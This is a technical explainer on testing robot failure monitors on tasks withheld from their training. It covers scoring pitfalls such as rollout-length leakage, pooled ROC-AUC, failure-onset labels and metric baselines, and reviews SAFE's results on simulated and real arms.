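# Testing robot failure monitors on unseen tasks, and why single-task tests overstate them

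## What does a robot failure monitor do, and what makes a task unseen?

A failure monitor is software that follows a robot's attempt at a task and raises an alarm when the attempt appears to be failing. The robot is controlled by a policy, a learned controller that turns camera images, the state of the robot's joints and usually a written instruction into actions. Policies can fail without warning, which can damage equipment or endanger people nearby, so the monitor is meant to stop the arm or call someone in time. For years most researchers built one monitor per task and tested it on that same task. Newer policies attempt tasks for which nobody has trained a monitor, so it now matters how well a monitor works on unseen tasks, meaning tasks that played no part in its training.

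*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) ran a real robot arm on 13 tasks, including "pick up the lid and place it on the pot". A vision-language-action model (VLA) controlled the arm. A VLA is a large policy built on a model that already handles images and text, which lets it attempt many tasks from written instructions. A rollout is one recorded attempt, labeled as a success or failure. Each rollout of the lid task ran for 400 timesteps, whether or not the lid ended up on the pot.

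The policy plans those 400 actions in chunks, which are short runs of future actions. It plans each chunk from the current images, the arm carries out some or all of it, and the policy then plans again from new images. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, ran a simulated robot with eight-action chunks, each lasting 400 milliseconds. With chunks of that size, the lid task would need 50 rounds of planning.

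In every round the monitor outputs a failure score, which should rise as failure becomes more likely. The score need not be a probability. One of the two monitors in *SAFE* adds up its outputs over time, so its score can go well above 1. When the score first exceeds a set level, called the alarm threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the system aborts the attempt or hands control to a person. Podolinsky and colleagues also demonstrated a milder response, in which the policy pauses, a correction moves the gripper towards its target, and the policy resumes.

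If the gripper closes just beside the lid, the policy may still go through the motions of placing it. Gu and colleagues recorded simulated robots doing much the same with other objects. The missed grasp is the failure onset, the moment when a mistake becomes apparent or a human operator would take over. An alarm at that moment leaves time for a second try, but one raised 200 steps later is of little use, even though it is correct.

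### What a monitor can read

Some monitors use the policy's internal features, the long lists of intermediate numbers a VLA computes as it works out its next chunk. A small second network learns to turn these features into a failure score. Gu and colleagues used networks of one or two layers, trained on both successful and failed rollouts. When they plotted one VLA's features on ten simulated tasks, those from failed attempts gathered in the same region whatever the task, which gave them reason to hope that such a monitor would work across tasks. A similar plot for the real arm showed no such clear region. Reading the features adds little computing time, about a tenth of a millisecond per round in Podolinsky and colleagues' measurements, because the policy computes them anyway. However, it requires access to the policy's internals, which the maker of a commercial model may not give.

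A monitor can also look for signs of failure in the robot's planned actions. Successive chunks overlap, so the part of the old plan that the arm has not yet carried out covers the same moments as the start of the new plan. If the old plan lowers the gripper onto the lid and the new one swings it away to the left, something is probably wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops this idea into a method called STAC, which needs no examples of failure. STAC compares distributions of possible plans rather than single plans, so the policy has to produce many candidates in each round. According to Gu and colleagues, the original version drew 256, and drawing even ten made one VLA about 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower. STAC is also likely to miss failures in which the plans stay consistent, such as when a policy goes through the motions of placing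 a lid it never picked up.

A success-only monitor avoids the effort of collecting failed rollouts. It learns what normal execution looks like from successful rollouts and treats departures from it as signs of failure. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a monitor that needs no failure data and combines two detectors, each of which catches failures the other misses. Learning only from successes is reasonable on a single task, because successful attempts at placing the lid resemble one another. Gu and colleagues object that it suits general-purpose policies badly, because a new task looks different from the old ones even when the robot performs it perfectly, and the monitor may mistake that difference for a failure.

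The remaining source is video. A vision-language model can take frames from the robot's camera, along with the instruction, and assess whether the attempt is making progress. Agia runs such a model alongside STAC during execution to catch attempts that make no progress but don't become erratic. The model needs no training on the task, but querying a large model takes time, and the arm keeps moving while the query runs. After the attempt, when delay matters less, the same kind of model can serve as a vision-language judge, which takes the recording and the instruction and decides whether the attempt succeeded. It can also label failures. Podolinsky and colleagues had Google's Gemini mark the failure onset and the type of mistake in each failed rollout, at about one cent per rollout.

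### Why general-purpose policies raise the problem

A monitor can be built specifically for a policy that does one task in one place. But a VLA accepts any instruction, and it fails more often on unfamiliar ones. Gu and colleagues (2025) cited success rates for an earlier generation of policies of 80 to 90% on tasks from a VLA's training and 30 to 60% on others. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for a newer Physical Intelligence model that are often above 90% on seen tasks and between 60 and 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot.

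Other 2026 results are much worse. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks that leaves eight, the "Open" tasks, out of the training data. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its September leaderboard, on which no specialised robot policy in the top ten succeeds on more than 4.25% of attempts at the Open tasks, although the best of them reaches 32% on long tasks from the training set. Difficulty alone does not explain the gap, because GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model with no robot-specific fine-tuning for the test, managed 31% on the Open tasks and only 8% on the long ones. *Zero-WAM* (2026) reports intermediate results, with average success rates of 11%, 17% and 47% for three policies on seven simulated tasks that they had not trained on.

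These numbers come from different robots and tasks, so they can't be meaningfully averaged. Even in the most favourable results, between a fifth and two fifths of attempts at unseen tasks fail, and nobody has a purpose-built monitor for those attempts.

### Splitting by task

Gu and colleagues contrast two ways of building failure monitors. In the older one, researchers collect rollouts of one task, train a monitor on them and use it to detect failures on that task, then start again for the next. The work grows with every task, and the test results don't show how well a monitor would do on a task not yet covered. A monitor for the lid task could score well by learning what a lid left on the table looks like, which wouldn't help with a drawer. In the newer approach, researchers train a single monitor on rollouts from several tasks, then use it on others for which it has had no rollouts.

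Each rollout is a sequence of observations, internal features and planned chunks, with a single label *y* that is 1 if the robot failed and 0 if it succeeded. The label doesn't record when the failure happened. At each step *t*, the monitor computes a failure score *s*(*t*) using only information available up to *t*. Researchers divide the rollouts into three groups: training rollouts from seen tasks, new rollouts of those same tasks, and all rollouts of the unseen tasks.

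Gu and colleagues used LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, with 50 rollouts per task. They withheld three tasks at random, which gave them 150 rollouts of unseen tasks. Of the 350 rollouts from the other seven tasks, they used 210 (60%) for training and kept 140 for testing the monitor on seen tasks. An older-style test would score the monitor only on those 140. The generalisation gap is the monitor's score on the 140 seen-task rollouts minus its score on the 150 unseen-task rollouts.

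*SAFE* used its fresh rollouts both to test the monitor and to choose its settings and alarm threshold. Podolinsky and colleagues separate these roles. They use 65% of the seen-task rollouts for training, 15% for choosing among versions of the monitor, 10% for setting the threshold and 10% for testing.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

A task can be new to the monitor, new to the policy, or new to both, and the word "unseen" covers all three.

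In *SAFE*'s tests on the LIBERO benchmark, the three withheld tasks were new only to the monitor. The policies' developers had already fine-tuned them on LIBERO, and one policy succeeded on 85% of its attempts across the ten tasks. The same was true of the real-robot test by Podolinsky and colleagues, who fine-tuned their policy on demonstrations of all eight tasks and then withheld one task at a time from the monitor.

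A task can also be familiar to the monitor but new to the policy. For the experiments on the real arm, which include the lid task, Gu and colleagues used a policy trained on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, and collected no demonstrations of their own 13 tasks. In each run, they gave the monitor rollouts from ten of those tasks, which made them familiar to the monitor but, at least nominally, new to the policy. The other three were new to both, as when a robot in someone's kitchen receives an instruction nobody planned for.

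When a task is new only to the monitor, the policy still behaves much as it was trained to, and its features and mistakes may stay close to those in the monitor's training data. When the task is also new to the policy, its behavior, features and mistakes can all change at once. A small gap on LIBERO is therefore weak evidence that the gap will be small in the kitchen.

Researchers can check whether a task is new to a monitor by looking at a list of its training tasks, but this is much harder to check for a policy. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is too large and varied for them to establish which tasks are truly unseen. In one of their main demonstrations, a robot loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer. They found only two episodes of their own in which a robot closes an air fryer, plus some footage from DROID. The Decoder's news article *Physical Intelligence shows robot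 model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID footage an arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is similar to loading a sweet potato. Chen and colleagues offer a clearer case because they publish their training set, which excludes the Open tasks. Even so, the skills those tasks require appear in the training data in other contexts, so the tasks use familiar movements for new goals.

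### Scoring a monitor on ten rollouts

The table illustrates the usual metrics with ten invented rollouts of the lid task, four failed and six successful, and an alarm threshold of 0.60. It lists only the highest failure score in each rollout because the alarm goes off if any score crosses the threshold.

| Rollout | Outcome | Highest failure score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 0.91 | Yes |
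| 2 | Failure | 0.78 | Yes |
| 3 | Failure | 0.66 | Yes |
| 4 | Failure | 0.35 | No |
| 5 | Success | 0.72 | Yes |
| 6 | Success | 0.52 | No |
| 7 | Success | 0.41 | No |
| 8 | Success | 0.30 | No |
| 9 | Success | 0.22 | No |
| 10 | Success | 0.15 | No |

The true-positive rate is the share of failed rollouts that trigger an alarm, here 3 of 4, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of successful rollouts that trigger one, here 1 of 6, or about 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.33 would catch the fourth failure but would also raise the false-positive rate to 3 of 6. Conformal calibration, a common method, uses successful rollouts to set a threshold meant to keep the false-positive rate below a chosen limit.

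Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on failures and the accuracy on successes, which here is (75% + 83%) / 2, or about 79%. Plain accuracy is nearly the same here, at 80%, but it is misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. If a policy succeeds 85% of the time, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right on 85% of rollouts, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as chance.

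ROC-AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half, so chance is again 50%. Four failures and six successes make 24 pairs. Rollouts 1 and 2 score higher than all six successes, rollout 3 scores higher than five, and rollout 4 scores higher than three. The failure therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, for a ROC-AUC of 83%.

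ROC-AUC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it can stay high even when the alarm becomes useless. If a new task raised every score in the table by 0.5, the ranking would not change and the ROC-AUC would still be 83%, but every rollout would score above the 0.60 threshold. The robot would stop on every attempt, and balanced accuracy would fall to 50%.

None of these metrics gives the probability that an alarm is genuine, which the person responding to it would want to know. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate it using Bayes' rule. If a share *p* of attempts fail, and the monitor has true-positive rate *T* and false-positive rate *F*, the share of alarms that are genuine is *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*). With the rates from the table and a policy that fails on 10% of attempts, one in three alarms is genuine. If the policy fails on 40%, which could well happen on an unseen task, three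 in four are genuine, even though the monitor is no better at telling failures from successes.

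## Which scoring choices can make a monitor look better than it is?

### When a clock gives the answer

In the LIBERO simulator, a rollout ends when the robot completes its task or, if it never does, at a time limit. Every failed rollout is therefore longer than every successful one. *SAFE* warns that a monitor could exploit this by using the elapsed time as its failure score, *s*(*t*) = *t*.

The table shows five invented rollouts of one task with a limit of 500 steps. The last column is for an ideal monitor, which outputs 1 from the failure onset onwards and 0 at all other times.

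| Rollout | Outcome | Length | Failure onset | Clock, full rollout | Clock, cut at step 180 | Ideal monitor, cut at step 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 180 | – | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| 2 | Success | 220 | – | 220 | 180 | 0 |
| 3 | Success | 260 | – | 260 | 180 | 0 |
| 4 | Failure | 500 | 120 | 500 | 180 | 1 |
| 5 | Failure | 500 | 230 | 500 | 180 | 0 |

On the full rollouts, the clock gives both failures a score of 500 and no success more than 260. The failure scores higher in all six pairs of a failure and a success, so the clock's ROC-AUC is 100%. A threshold of 260 also gives it a balanced accuracy of 100%. But its alarm comes at step 261, after both failures have begun, and would come then whatever the robot was doing.

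Real rollouts can differ in length just as sharply. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that on LIBERO-Spatial, another set of ten LIBERO tasks, successful rollouts took a median of 13 rounds of planning and failed ones 28. The number of rounds alone gave a ROC-AUC of 100%. When monitors were scored on just the first five rounds of each rollout, ROC-AUC fell to between 44% and 63%. Removing the difference in length may not explain all of that fall, because many failures have probably not begun by the fifth round.

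A monitor can benefit from elapsed time even if it doesn't track time. *SAFE* scores each rollout by its highest failure score so far, which can't fall as time passes. It uses the highest score because crossing the threshold once sets off the alarm. An average would hide false alarms. For example, a score that jumps to 0.80 in one round and stays at 0.10 in the other 49 averages 0.11, but it would still stop the robot at a threshold of 0.60.

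Scoring a rollout by its highest output is the right choice, but that score can only rise as the rollout goes on. Suppose a monitor outputs a fresh random number at every step. A 500-step failure then gets 500 draws and a 180-step success gets 180, so the failure has the higher maximum with probability 500/680, or 74%. Across the six pairs in the table, this monitor would have an average ROC-AUC of about 70%. The monitor in *SAFE* that adds up its outputs is even more sensitive to rollout length. If it output a constant 0.5 per step, its score would depend only on the number of steps.

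### What a cut removes

The usual remedy is to cut the rollouts to equal length before scoring them. *SAFE* cuts every LIBERO rollout to the length of the shortest rollout of the same task, while *Tri-Info* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the shortest successful one. Within a LIBERO task the two rules agree, because the shortest rollout is a success if the robot succeeded at all. They can differ on a real robot if an operator stops some failing attempts early. The rule in *SAFE* would then cut every rollout to the length of the attempt stopped earliest. The rule in *Tri-Info* would keep more of each rollout, but some of the stopped attempts could still be shorter than the rest, so elapsed time would again give information about the outcome.

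In the table, the cut falls at step 180. The clock now gives every rollout the same score, so all six pairs tie and its ROC-AUC drops to 50%, as it should. However, rollout 5 doesn't go wrong until step 230, so the cut removes its failure even though it is still labeled a failure. The ideal monitor scores rollout 4 above all three successes but gives rollout 5 the same score as them, so its ROC-AUC is only 75%.

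Cutting rollouts short removes some kinds of failure more often than others. Podolinsky and colleagues ran π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, on LIBERO-10, with the camera view partly blocked in half the rollouts. Grasp failures began after 9.6 seconds on average, and failures to place or insert an object after 15.2 seconds, so a cut is more likely to remove a failed placement than a failed grasp. It also removes any failure in which the robot is merely too slow, because that counts as a failure only when time runs out.

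Researchers can check how many of the failures they lose by cutting recordings short. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) reports such a check for a related problem, finding defective demonstrations in a policy's training data. The defective demonstrations ran to a limit of 500 steps because the arm kept moving after it dropped a bowl. A measure of path length had a ROC-AUC of 100%, which fell to 50% after a cut at step 324, the length of the shortest success. In 91% of the defective demonstrations, the gripper had already released the bowl by then, so the cut removed few of the defects.

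Li and colleagues also describe a correction, risk-set ROC-AUC, that keeps late failures. At each moment, it compares a failed rollout only with others that are still running. In the table, this would include rollout 5 again after step 230, but only rollout 3 would be left to compare it with, and only until step 260.

Another way to keep a monitor from using an attempt's length to predict failure is to run all attempts at a task for the same length of time, as *SAFE* does on the real arm and in SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates real robot set-ups. But a monitor scored on the whole recording can still use what happens after the failure. If the robot fails at step 100 of 400, three quarters of the recording comes after the failure.

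*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a ROC-AUC of 100% for every monitor tested on the simulated LIBERO-Spatial tasks, but the best monitor on a physical robot reached 84%, with a 95% interval from 64% to 100%. The monitors had at most 11 failures of one robot task and 14 of the other to learn from. To check whether this scarcity explained the gap, the researchers drew equally small samples from the simulated rollouts of OpenVLA, an openly available VLA. The median ROC-AUC stayed between 86% and 100%, compared with 70% and 60% on the two robot tasks. They concluded that the difference came from how much of each failure the recordings contained. In the failed OpenVLA rollouts, 64 to 66% of the frames came after the failure onset. Those rollouts also ran to the step limit, so elapsed time may have helped the monitors identify them too.

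### Comparing rollouts from different tasks

When researchers pool several tasks, many of the pairs behind the ROC-AUC come from different tasks. Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts at each of two tasks. It fails 10 times at task A and 90 times at task B. A monitor ignores the robot and outputs 0 for every rollout of A and 1 for every rollout of B. The pool contains 100 failures and 100 successes, which make 10,000 pairs:

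- In 8,100 pairs, the failure comes from B and the success from A, so the failure scores higher.
- In 100 pairs, the failure comes from A and the success from B, so the failure scores lower.
- In 1,800 pairs, both come from the same task, so they tie and count as half.

The pooled ROC-AUC is (8,100 + 900) / 10,000, or 90%. Within each task, every pair ties, so the within-task ROC-AUC is 50%. The monitor could help someone choose which task to give the robot, but it couldn't help them decide which attempt to stop.

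Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, found this effect on a large scale in tests of monitors for software agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming and other multi-step tasks. In their datasets, the same model had attempted the same task several times, yet more than 99.93% of the pairs behind the pooled ROC-AUC compared different tasks or different models. Scores based only on difficulty reached up to 94.5% on the pooled data but exactly 50% within tasks. Actual monitors scored only 50 to 55% within tasks early in an attempt, while stopping attempts early became worthwhile only at roughly 84 to 93%. Robot tests usually involve far fewer tasks, so the distortion should be smaller, but even with three tasks of equal size and equal failure rates, two thirds of the pairs compare different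 tasks.

Pooling several policies can also make a monitor look better than it is. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) examines predictions that combine an AI agent's ability with a task's difficulty. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced a ROC-AUC of 71.5%, because the agents differed in ability. Similarly, a robot monitor tested on a strong and a weak policy together could score higher just by detecting which policy is running.

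Several robot studies prevent a monitor from scoring well just by recognizing the task. On the real arm, *SAFE* uses 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts of each task. With equal failure rates, a monitor that only identifies the task would rank as many pairs of failed and successful rollouts from different tasks correctly as incorrectly, and so score 50% on them. Podolinsky and colleagues withhold one real-robot task at a time, so each unseen-task score comes from a single task. *VLA-FAIL* reports separate results for each of its six real-robot tasks.

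The SimplerEnv test in *SAFE* has less protection against monitors that score well just by recognising the task. For each of two robots, it computes one ROC-AUC over three seen tasks pooled together and another on a single unseen task. On one of the robots, the policy succeeded on 44%, 88% and 79% of its attempts at three of the tasks. If those were the seen tasks, a monitor that only recognised the task would score about 73% on them and 50% on the fourth. It would show a 23-point generalisation gap without detecting any failures. How much of the real monitors' seen-task performance comes from recognising the task can't be determined from the published scores.

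Pooling can also make a monitor look worse. Suppose a monitor ranks every failure above every success within each of two balanced tasks, but gives all rollouts of one task higher scores than all rollouts of the other. Its ROC-AUC is 100% within each task but 75% when the tasks are pooled. The lower number reflects a real defect, because no single alarm threshold would separate failures from successes in both tasks.

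Per-task scores can mislead if some tasks are left out. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) plots per-task ROC curves for a signal based on the consistency of a robot policy's predicted futures, but only for tasks on which successful rollouts were more consistent than failed ones. This excludes every task on which the signal was misleading. Even a worthless signal would meet this criterion on about half the tasks by chance, and would look mildly useful on those.

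### Giving credit for early alarms

ROC-AUC scores an alarm at the last step the same as one that leaves time to intervene. *SAFE* therefore also reports mean detection time. For each failed rollout, this is the time of the first alarm divided by the rollout's length, or 1 if there is no alarm. A monitor that raises the alarm at the start of every rollout gets a perfect score of 0, so *SAFE* plots detection time against balanced accuracy, which is 50% for that monitor. Detection time also depends on the time limit. An alarm at step 150 scores 0.30 if failed rollouts run for 500 steps, but 0.15 if they run for 1,000.

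Podolinsky and colleagues measure timing against the failure onset instead. Their early true-positive rate, *E*, is the share of failed rollouts in which the first alarm comes at or before the onset. A later alarm counts as a miss. They plot *E* against the false-positive rate *f*, but only up to 40%, since a monitor that interrupts more successful attempts than that would be impractical. They then divide the area under the curve by its width:

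early-detection area = (1 / 0.4) × ∫ *E*(*f*) d*f*, from *f* = 0 to *f* = 0.4

A monitor that catches every failure in time without false alarms scores 100%, while a random alarm can expect at most 20%, rather than 50%. A random alarm goes off equally often in failed and successful rollouts, so its true-positive rate equals its false-positive rate, *f*. Some of its alarms may come after the onset and not count towards *E*(*f*), so *E*(*f*) is at most *f*. The integral of *f* from 0 to 0.4 is 0.08, and dividing that by 0.4 gives 20%.

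The 25.8% that Podolinsky and colleagues report for their own monitor on withheld real-robot tasks is thus slightly above chance, not far below it. The figure is also noisy, because each real-robot threshold is based on only 12 to 14 successful rollouts and the curves don't begin until a false-positive rate of about 8%. The clock from the five-rollout example does badly on this metric because, to catch rollout 5 by step 230, it would also have to interrupt rollout 3, which goes on to succeed at step 260.

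*VLA-FAIL* introduces a metric called AUCPDT, the area under the penalised detection time curve, which doesn't need a failure onset. It combines detection time with precision, the share of alarms that are genuine. Raising the threshold usually makes alarms more precise but later. For each threshold, *D* is the mean detection time over failed rollouts, with missed failures counted as 1, and *P* is the precision. The calculation keeps only thresholds that no other threshold beats on both, puts them in order of precision and adds up

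AUCPDT = Σ (*P*ₖ − *P*ₖ₋₁) × *D*ₖ

The sum covers precision levels from the failure rate *p* up to 1, and a lower total is better. It starts at *p* because a monitor that raises an alarm at the first step of every rollout already has that precision, with a detection time of 0. A monitor with no signal can't raise its precision above *p*, so *D* is 1 over the whole range and AUCPDT is 1 − *p*. Such a monitor scores 0.80 on a task that the robot fails 20% of the time and 0.20 on a task that it fails 80% of the time, though 0.20 would be a very good result on the first task.

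The precision-recall area, which *VLA-FAIL* also reports, has the same weakness. It averages precision over all levels of recall (the true-positive rate). A random alarm has equal true-positive and false-positive rates, so by Bayes' rule its precision equals the failure rate *p*, and its precision-recall area is about *p*. Because the area rises with the failure rate, as precision does, it can fairly compare two monitors on the same rollouts but not scores from different tasks. It would be especially misleading as a measure of the generalisation gap, because robots tend to fail more often on unseen tasks, and that alone could shrink the gap or even make it negative.

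| Metric | Better when | No-signal score, 20% of attempts fail | No-signal score, 80% of attempts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | Higher | 50% | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | Higher | 50% | 50% |
| Early-detection area | Higher | At most 20% | At most 20% |
| Precision-recall area | Higher | About 20% | About 80% |
| AUCPDT | Lower | 0.80 | 0.20 |

### Deciding when a failure began

An early-detection score also depends on who or what labels the failure onset. *SAFE* compares onsets that people marked by hand with the monitors' mean detection times, which doesn't show whether individual alarms came in time. Suppose one failure begins 20% of the way through its rollout and its alarm comes at 50%, while another begins at 80% and its alarm comes at 30%. The average alarm, at 40%, precedes the average onset, at 50%, even though the alarm for the first failure was late.

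Podolinsky and colleagues use Gemini to label the onset of failure in each failed rollout. Gemini first estimates the onset from the whole video, then picks a single frame from a slowed-down clip around that time. The instructions define the onset in the usual way, but add that if the robot behaves sensibly and is merely too slow, the onset is the end of the rollout. Any alarm during such a slow rollout counts as early, even one triggered by a timer, but these rollouts made up only 2.7% of π0.5's failures on LIBERO-10 and 1.6% of failures on the real robot.

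To test how much the onset labels mattered, Podolinsky and colleagues moved every onset later and recalculated the scores. All the monitors improved, because more of their alarms now counted as early. On withheld tasks from LIBERO-X, a larger simulated benchmark, a two-second shift added 2.1 to 2.4 points to their own monitor's early-detection area and 3.5 to 4.0 points to that of a monitor from *SAFE*. The ranking of monitors on LIBERO-X stayed the same, but on the real robot a one-second shift was enough for the *SAFE* monitor to overtake theirs. A one-second error is large there, because more than half of the real-robot failures were missed grasps, which began after 4.7 seconds on average.

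The onset of a failure is sometimes unclear. Yang and colleagues point out that a successful grasp and a failed one can differ by less than a millimetre after approaches that look identical. They therefore train their monitor with every step labelled by the final outcome, instead of marking where a failure begins. *VLA-FAIL* avoids onset labels because they take a lot of work and become arbitrary when a policy can retry. If a gripper misses the lid at step 120, tries again and misses at step 200, either step could be the onset, so an alarm at step 150 could be scored as late or early. If the second try succeeds, the same alarm counts as false, even though the robot had missed the lid.

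## How much do monitors lose on tasks withheld from training?

The best monitor in *SAFE* lost about 3 points of ROC-AUC on withheld tasks in simulation and about 23 on a real robot arm. Two other teams have since rerun the monitor with other task splits, policies and robots, and most of the losses they found were between 4 and 20 points.

### Two monitors that read the policy's features

Each time the policy plans a chunk of actions, Gu and colleagues take the feature vectors from its last layer, just before the policy turns them into actions. A VLA produces several of these vectors each time, so the researchers reduce them to one, for instance by averaging them or keeping only the last. For most policies, they tried several ways of doing this and kept the one that scored best on the seen tasks.

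Their SAFE-MLP monitor passes the resulting vector *e*ₜ through a two-layer network *g* and squashes the output to a number between 0 and 1 with a function σ. The failure score is the running total:

*s*(*t*) = σ(*g*(*e*₁)) + σ(*g*(*e*₂)) + … + σ(*g*(*e*ₜ))

After *t* steps, the score *s*(*t*) lies between 0 and *t*. Training minimizes a loss to which each failed rollout adds Σ(*t* − *s*(*t*)) and each successful rollout adds Σ*s*(*t*). This pushes the score towards *t* in failed rollouts and towards 0 in successful ones.

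Suppose a failed rollout has three steps and the network outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The running totals are 0.2, 0.7 and 1.6, against targets of 1, 2 and 3, so the loss is 0.8 + 1.3 + 1.4 = 3.5. The step 1 output is included in all three totals, but the step 3 output only in the last. Training therefore has the strongest effect on the earliest outputs, which usually come before the robot has made a mistake.

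That may be part of why SAFE-MLP can raise alarms so early. With π0-FAST, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, it flagged 40% of the failures on LIBERO-10 after the first timestep. An alarm that early must come from the instruction, the starting scene or the policy's first plan rather than from a mistake, and it may partly reflect recognition of a task on which the policy often fails.

The other monitor, SAFE-LSTM, uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It outputs a score between 0 and 1 at every step, and its loss is the standard one for yes-or-no predictions, added up over the rollout:

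−Σ[*y* log *s*(*t*) + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*(*t*))]

For a failed rollout, where *y* is 1, only the left-hand term remains, and it grows large when the score is close to 0.

Both losses apply the final label to every step. If a robot carries a pot correctly for 100 steps and then drops it, both losses count those 100 steps as failure too. Gu and colleagues accept this because it means they don't have to mark by hand when each failure begins. They also keep the networks small to limit memorisation of the training tasks, and training one typically takes less than a minute.

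### The tasks, the policies and the competition

On LIBERO-10, Gu and colleagues monitored three policies. OpenVLA succeeded 54% of the time, π0-FAST 60%, and π0, a related model that generates actions differently, 85%. In SimplerEnv, they monitored a reimplementation of π0 on two simulated robots, one modelled on Google's robot and the other on a small arm called WidowX. Each robot had four tasks, with 100 rollouts per task. They left out picking up a Coke can because the policy succeeded 98% of the time, which left too few failures to detect. They trained the monitors on about two thirds of the rollouts from seen tasks.

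The real-robot experiments used a Franka arm controlled by π0-FAST. They included 780 rollouts across 13 tasks, and each split withheld three tasks, with 180 rollouts, from training. The results are averages over three random splits in simulation and five on the arm.

They compared their monitors with 17 other scores, 11 of which they could also run on the Franka. Several of these measure distance in feature space. They store the features from training rollouts and compute, for each new vector,

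*s*(*t*) = distance to the successful features − distance to the failed features

The Euclidean nearest-neighbour version averages the straight-line distance to the closest few stored vectors. The Mahalanobis version measures distance from the whole set, allowing for how widely the features vary in each direction. Two further methods, RND and LogpZO, train networks to estimate how unusual a feature vector is. Researchers normally use both as success-only monitors, but Gu and colleagues gave each a second network trained on failures and subtracted its output in the same way. Their results for these two methods therefore probably overstate how well true success-only monitors would have done, since the adapted versions also used failure data.

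The remaining scores need little or no training. Some use the probabilities the policy assigns to its actions. Others measure how much ten sampled candidate actions differ, and two are versions of STAC.

### Similar on seen tasks, far apart on unseen ones

The table gives ROC-AUC in per cent for six of the monitors, with gaps calculated before rounding. The simulation columns average the three LIBERO-10 tests and the SimplerEnv test.

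| Monitor | Simulation, seen | Simulation, unseen | Gap | Franka, seen | Franka, unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 81.4 | 78.0 | 3.4 | 86.8 | 64.2 | 22.6 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 82.3 | 77.0 | 5.2 | 77.3 | 58.7 | 18.6 |
| Euclidean nearest-neighbour | 80.9 | 69.6 | 11.2 | 80.4 | 60.3 | 20.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3 | 67.5 | 12.8 | 75.5 | 53.9 | 21.6 |
| LogpZO | 79.7 | 71.0 | 8.7 | 64.4 | 52.2 | 12.2 |
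| RND | 74.6 | 66.0 | 8.6 | 62.0 | 45.8 | 16.2 |

Five of the six monitors score within 3 points of one another on seen tasks in simulation, but the same five are spread over more than 10 points on unseen tasks. Someone who tested only on seen tasks would therefore have little reason to prefer any of the five, and wouldn't know how well their choice would do on unseen tasks.

Most of the Mahalanobis monitor's average loss comes from SimplerEnv, where its score fell from 88.4% to 52.8% with only one task withheld per robot. On LIBERO-10 it lost between 3 and 10 points, depending on the policy.

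On the Franka, no monitor did well on unseen tasks. SAFE-MLP scored highest, at 64.2%, and RND scored slightly below chance. A small gap between seen-task and unseen-task scores is a good sign only if the seen-task score is high. LogpZO had the smallest gap on the Franka only because it scored just 14 points above chance on seen tasks. It kept about 2 of those points on unseen tasks, while SAFE-MLP kept 14 of its 37. Outside the Franka results, PCA-KMeans, another distance-based method, had a gap of just 2 points because it scored close to 50% on both kinds of task.

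### The "failure zone"

Gu and colleagues had reason to expect better results on unseen tasks, because failures on different tasks fell in the same region of their plot of π0-FAST's features on LIBERO-10. They called this region the "failure zone". They made the plot with t-SNE, which maps long vectors to points in two dimensions and tends to keep near neighbours together. t-SNE uses no success or failure labels, so any grouping of failures comes from the features themselves. In one example, the features stayed outside the zone while the robot made progress and moved into it after the robot dropped a pot.

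The zone probably formed because π0-FAST's actions usually became unstable when it failed in that simulator, and the arm swung into strange positions outside the camera's view. With the arm out of view, the images look much the same whatever the task. π0 showed a similar zone. OpenVLA tended to freeze or shake in place, and its failures formed small clumps scattered across the plot. On the Franka, successes and failures were not easy to tell apart by eye.

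Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more diverse, so their failures had no common meaning and a monitor could not carry much over from one task to the next. If a shared zone is what makes a monitor transfer, the gap should be smallest where the zone is clearest. The results for SAFE-MLP don't follow that pattern:

| Policy and test | Failures in the plot | Seen | Unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
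| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | One shared region | 90.1 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | One shared region | 73.5 | 73.3 | 0.2 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | Scattered clumps | 72.7 | 73.5 | −0.8 |
| π0-FAST, Franka | Mixed with successes | 86.8 | 64.2 | 22.6 |

OpenVLA has no gap between seen and unseen tasks even though it lacks a shared zone, while π0-FAST, whose shared zone inspired the method, has the largest gap of the three on LIBERO-10. The Franka plot is also a poor guide to what the features contain. A monitor that scores 86.8% on seen tasks must be finding something in the features that separates failures from successes, but it doesn't carry over well to other tasks.

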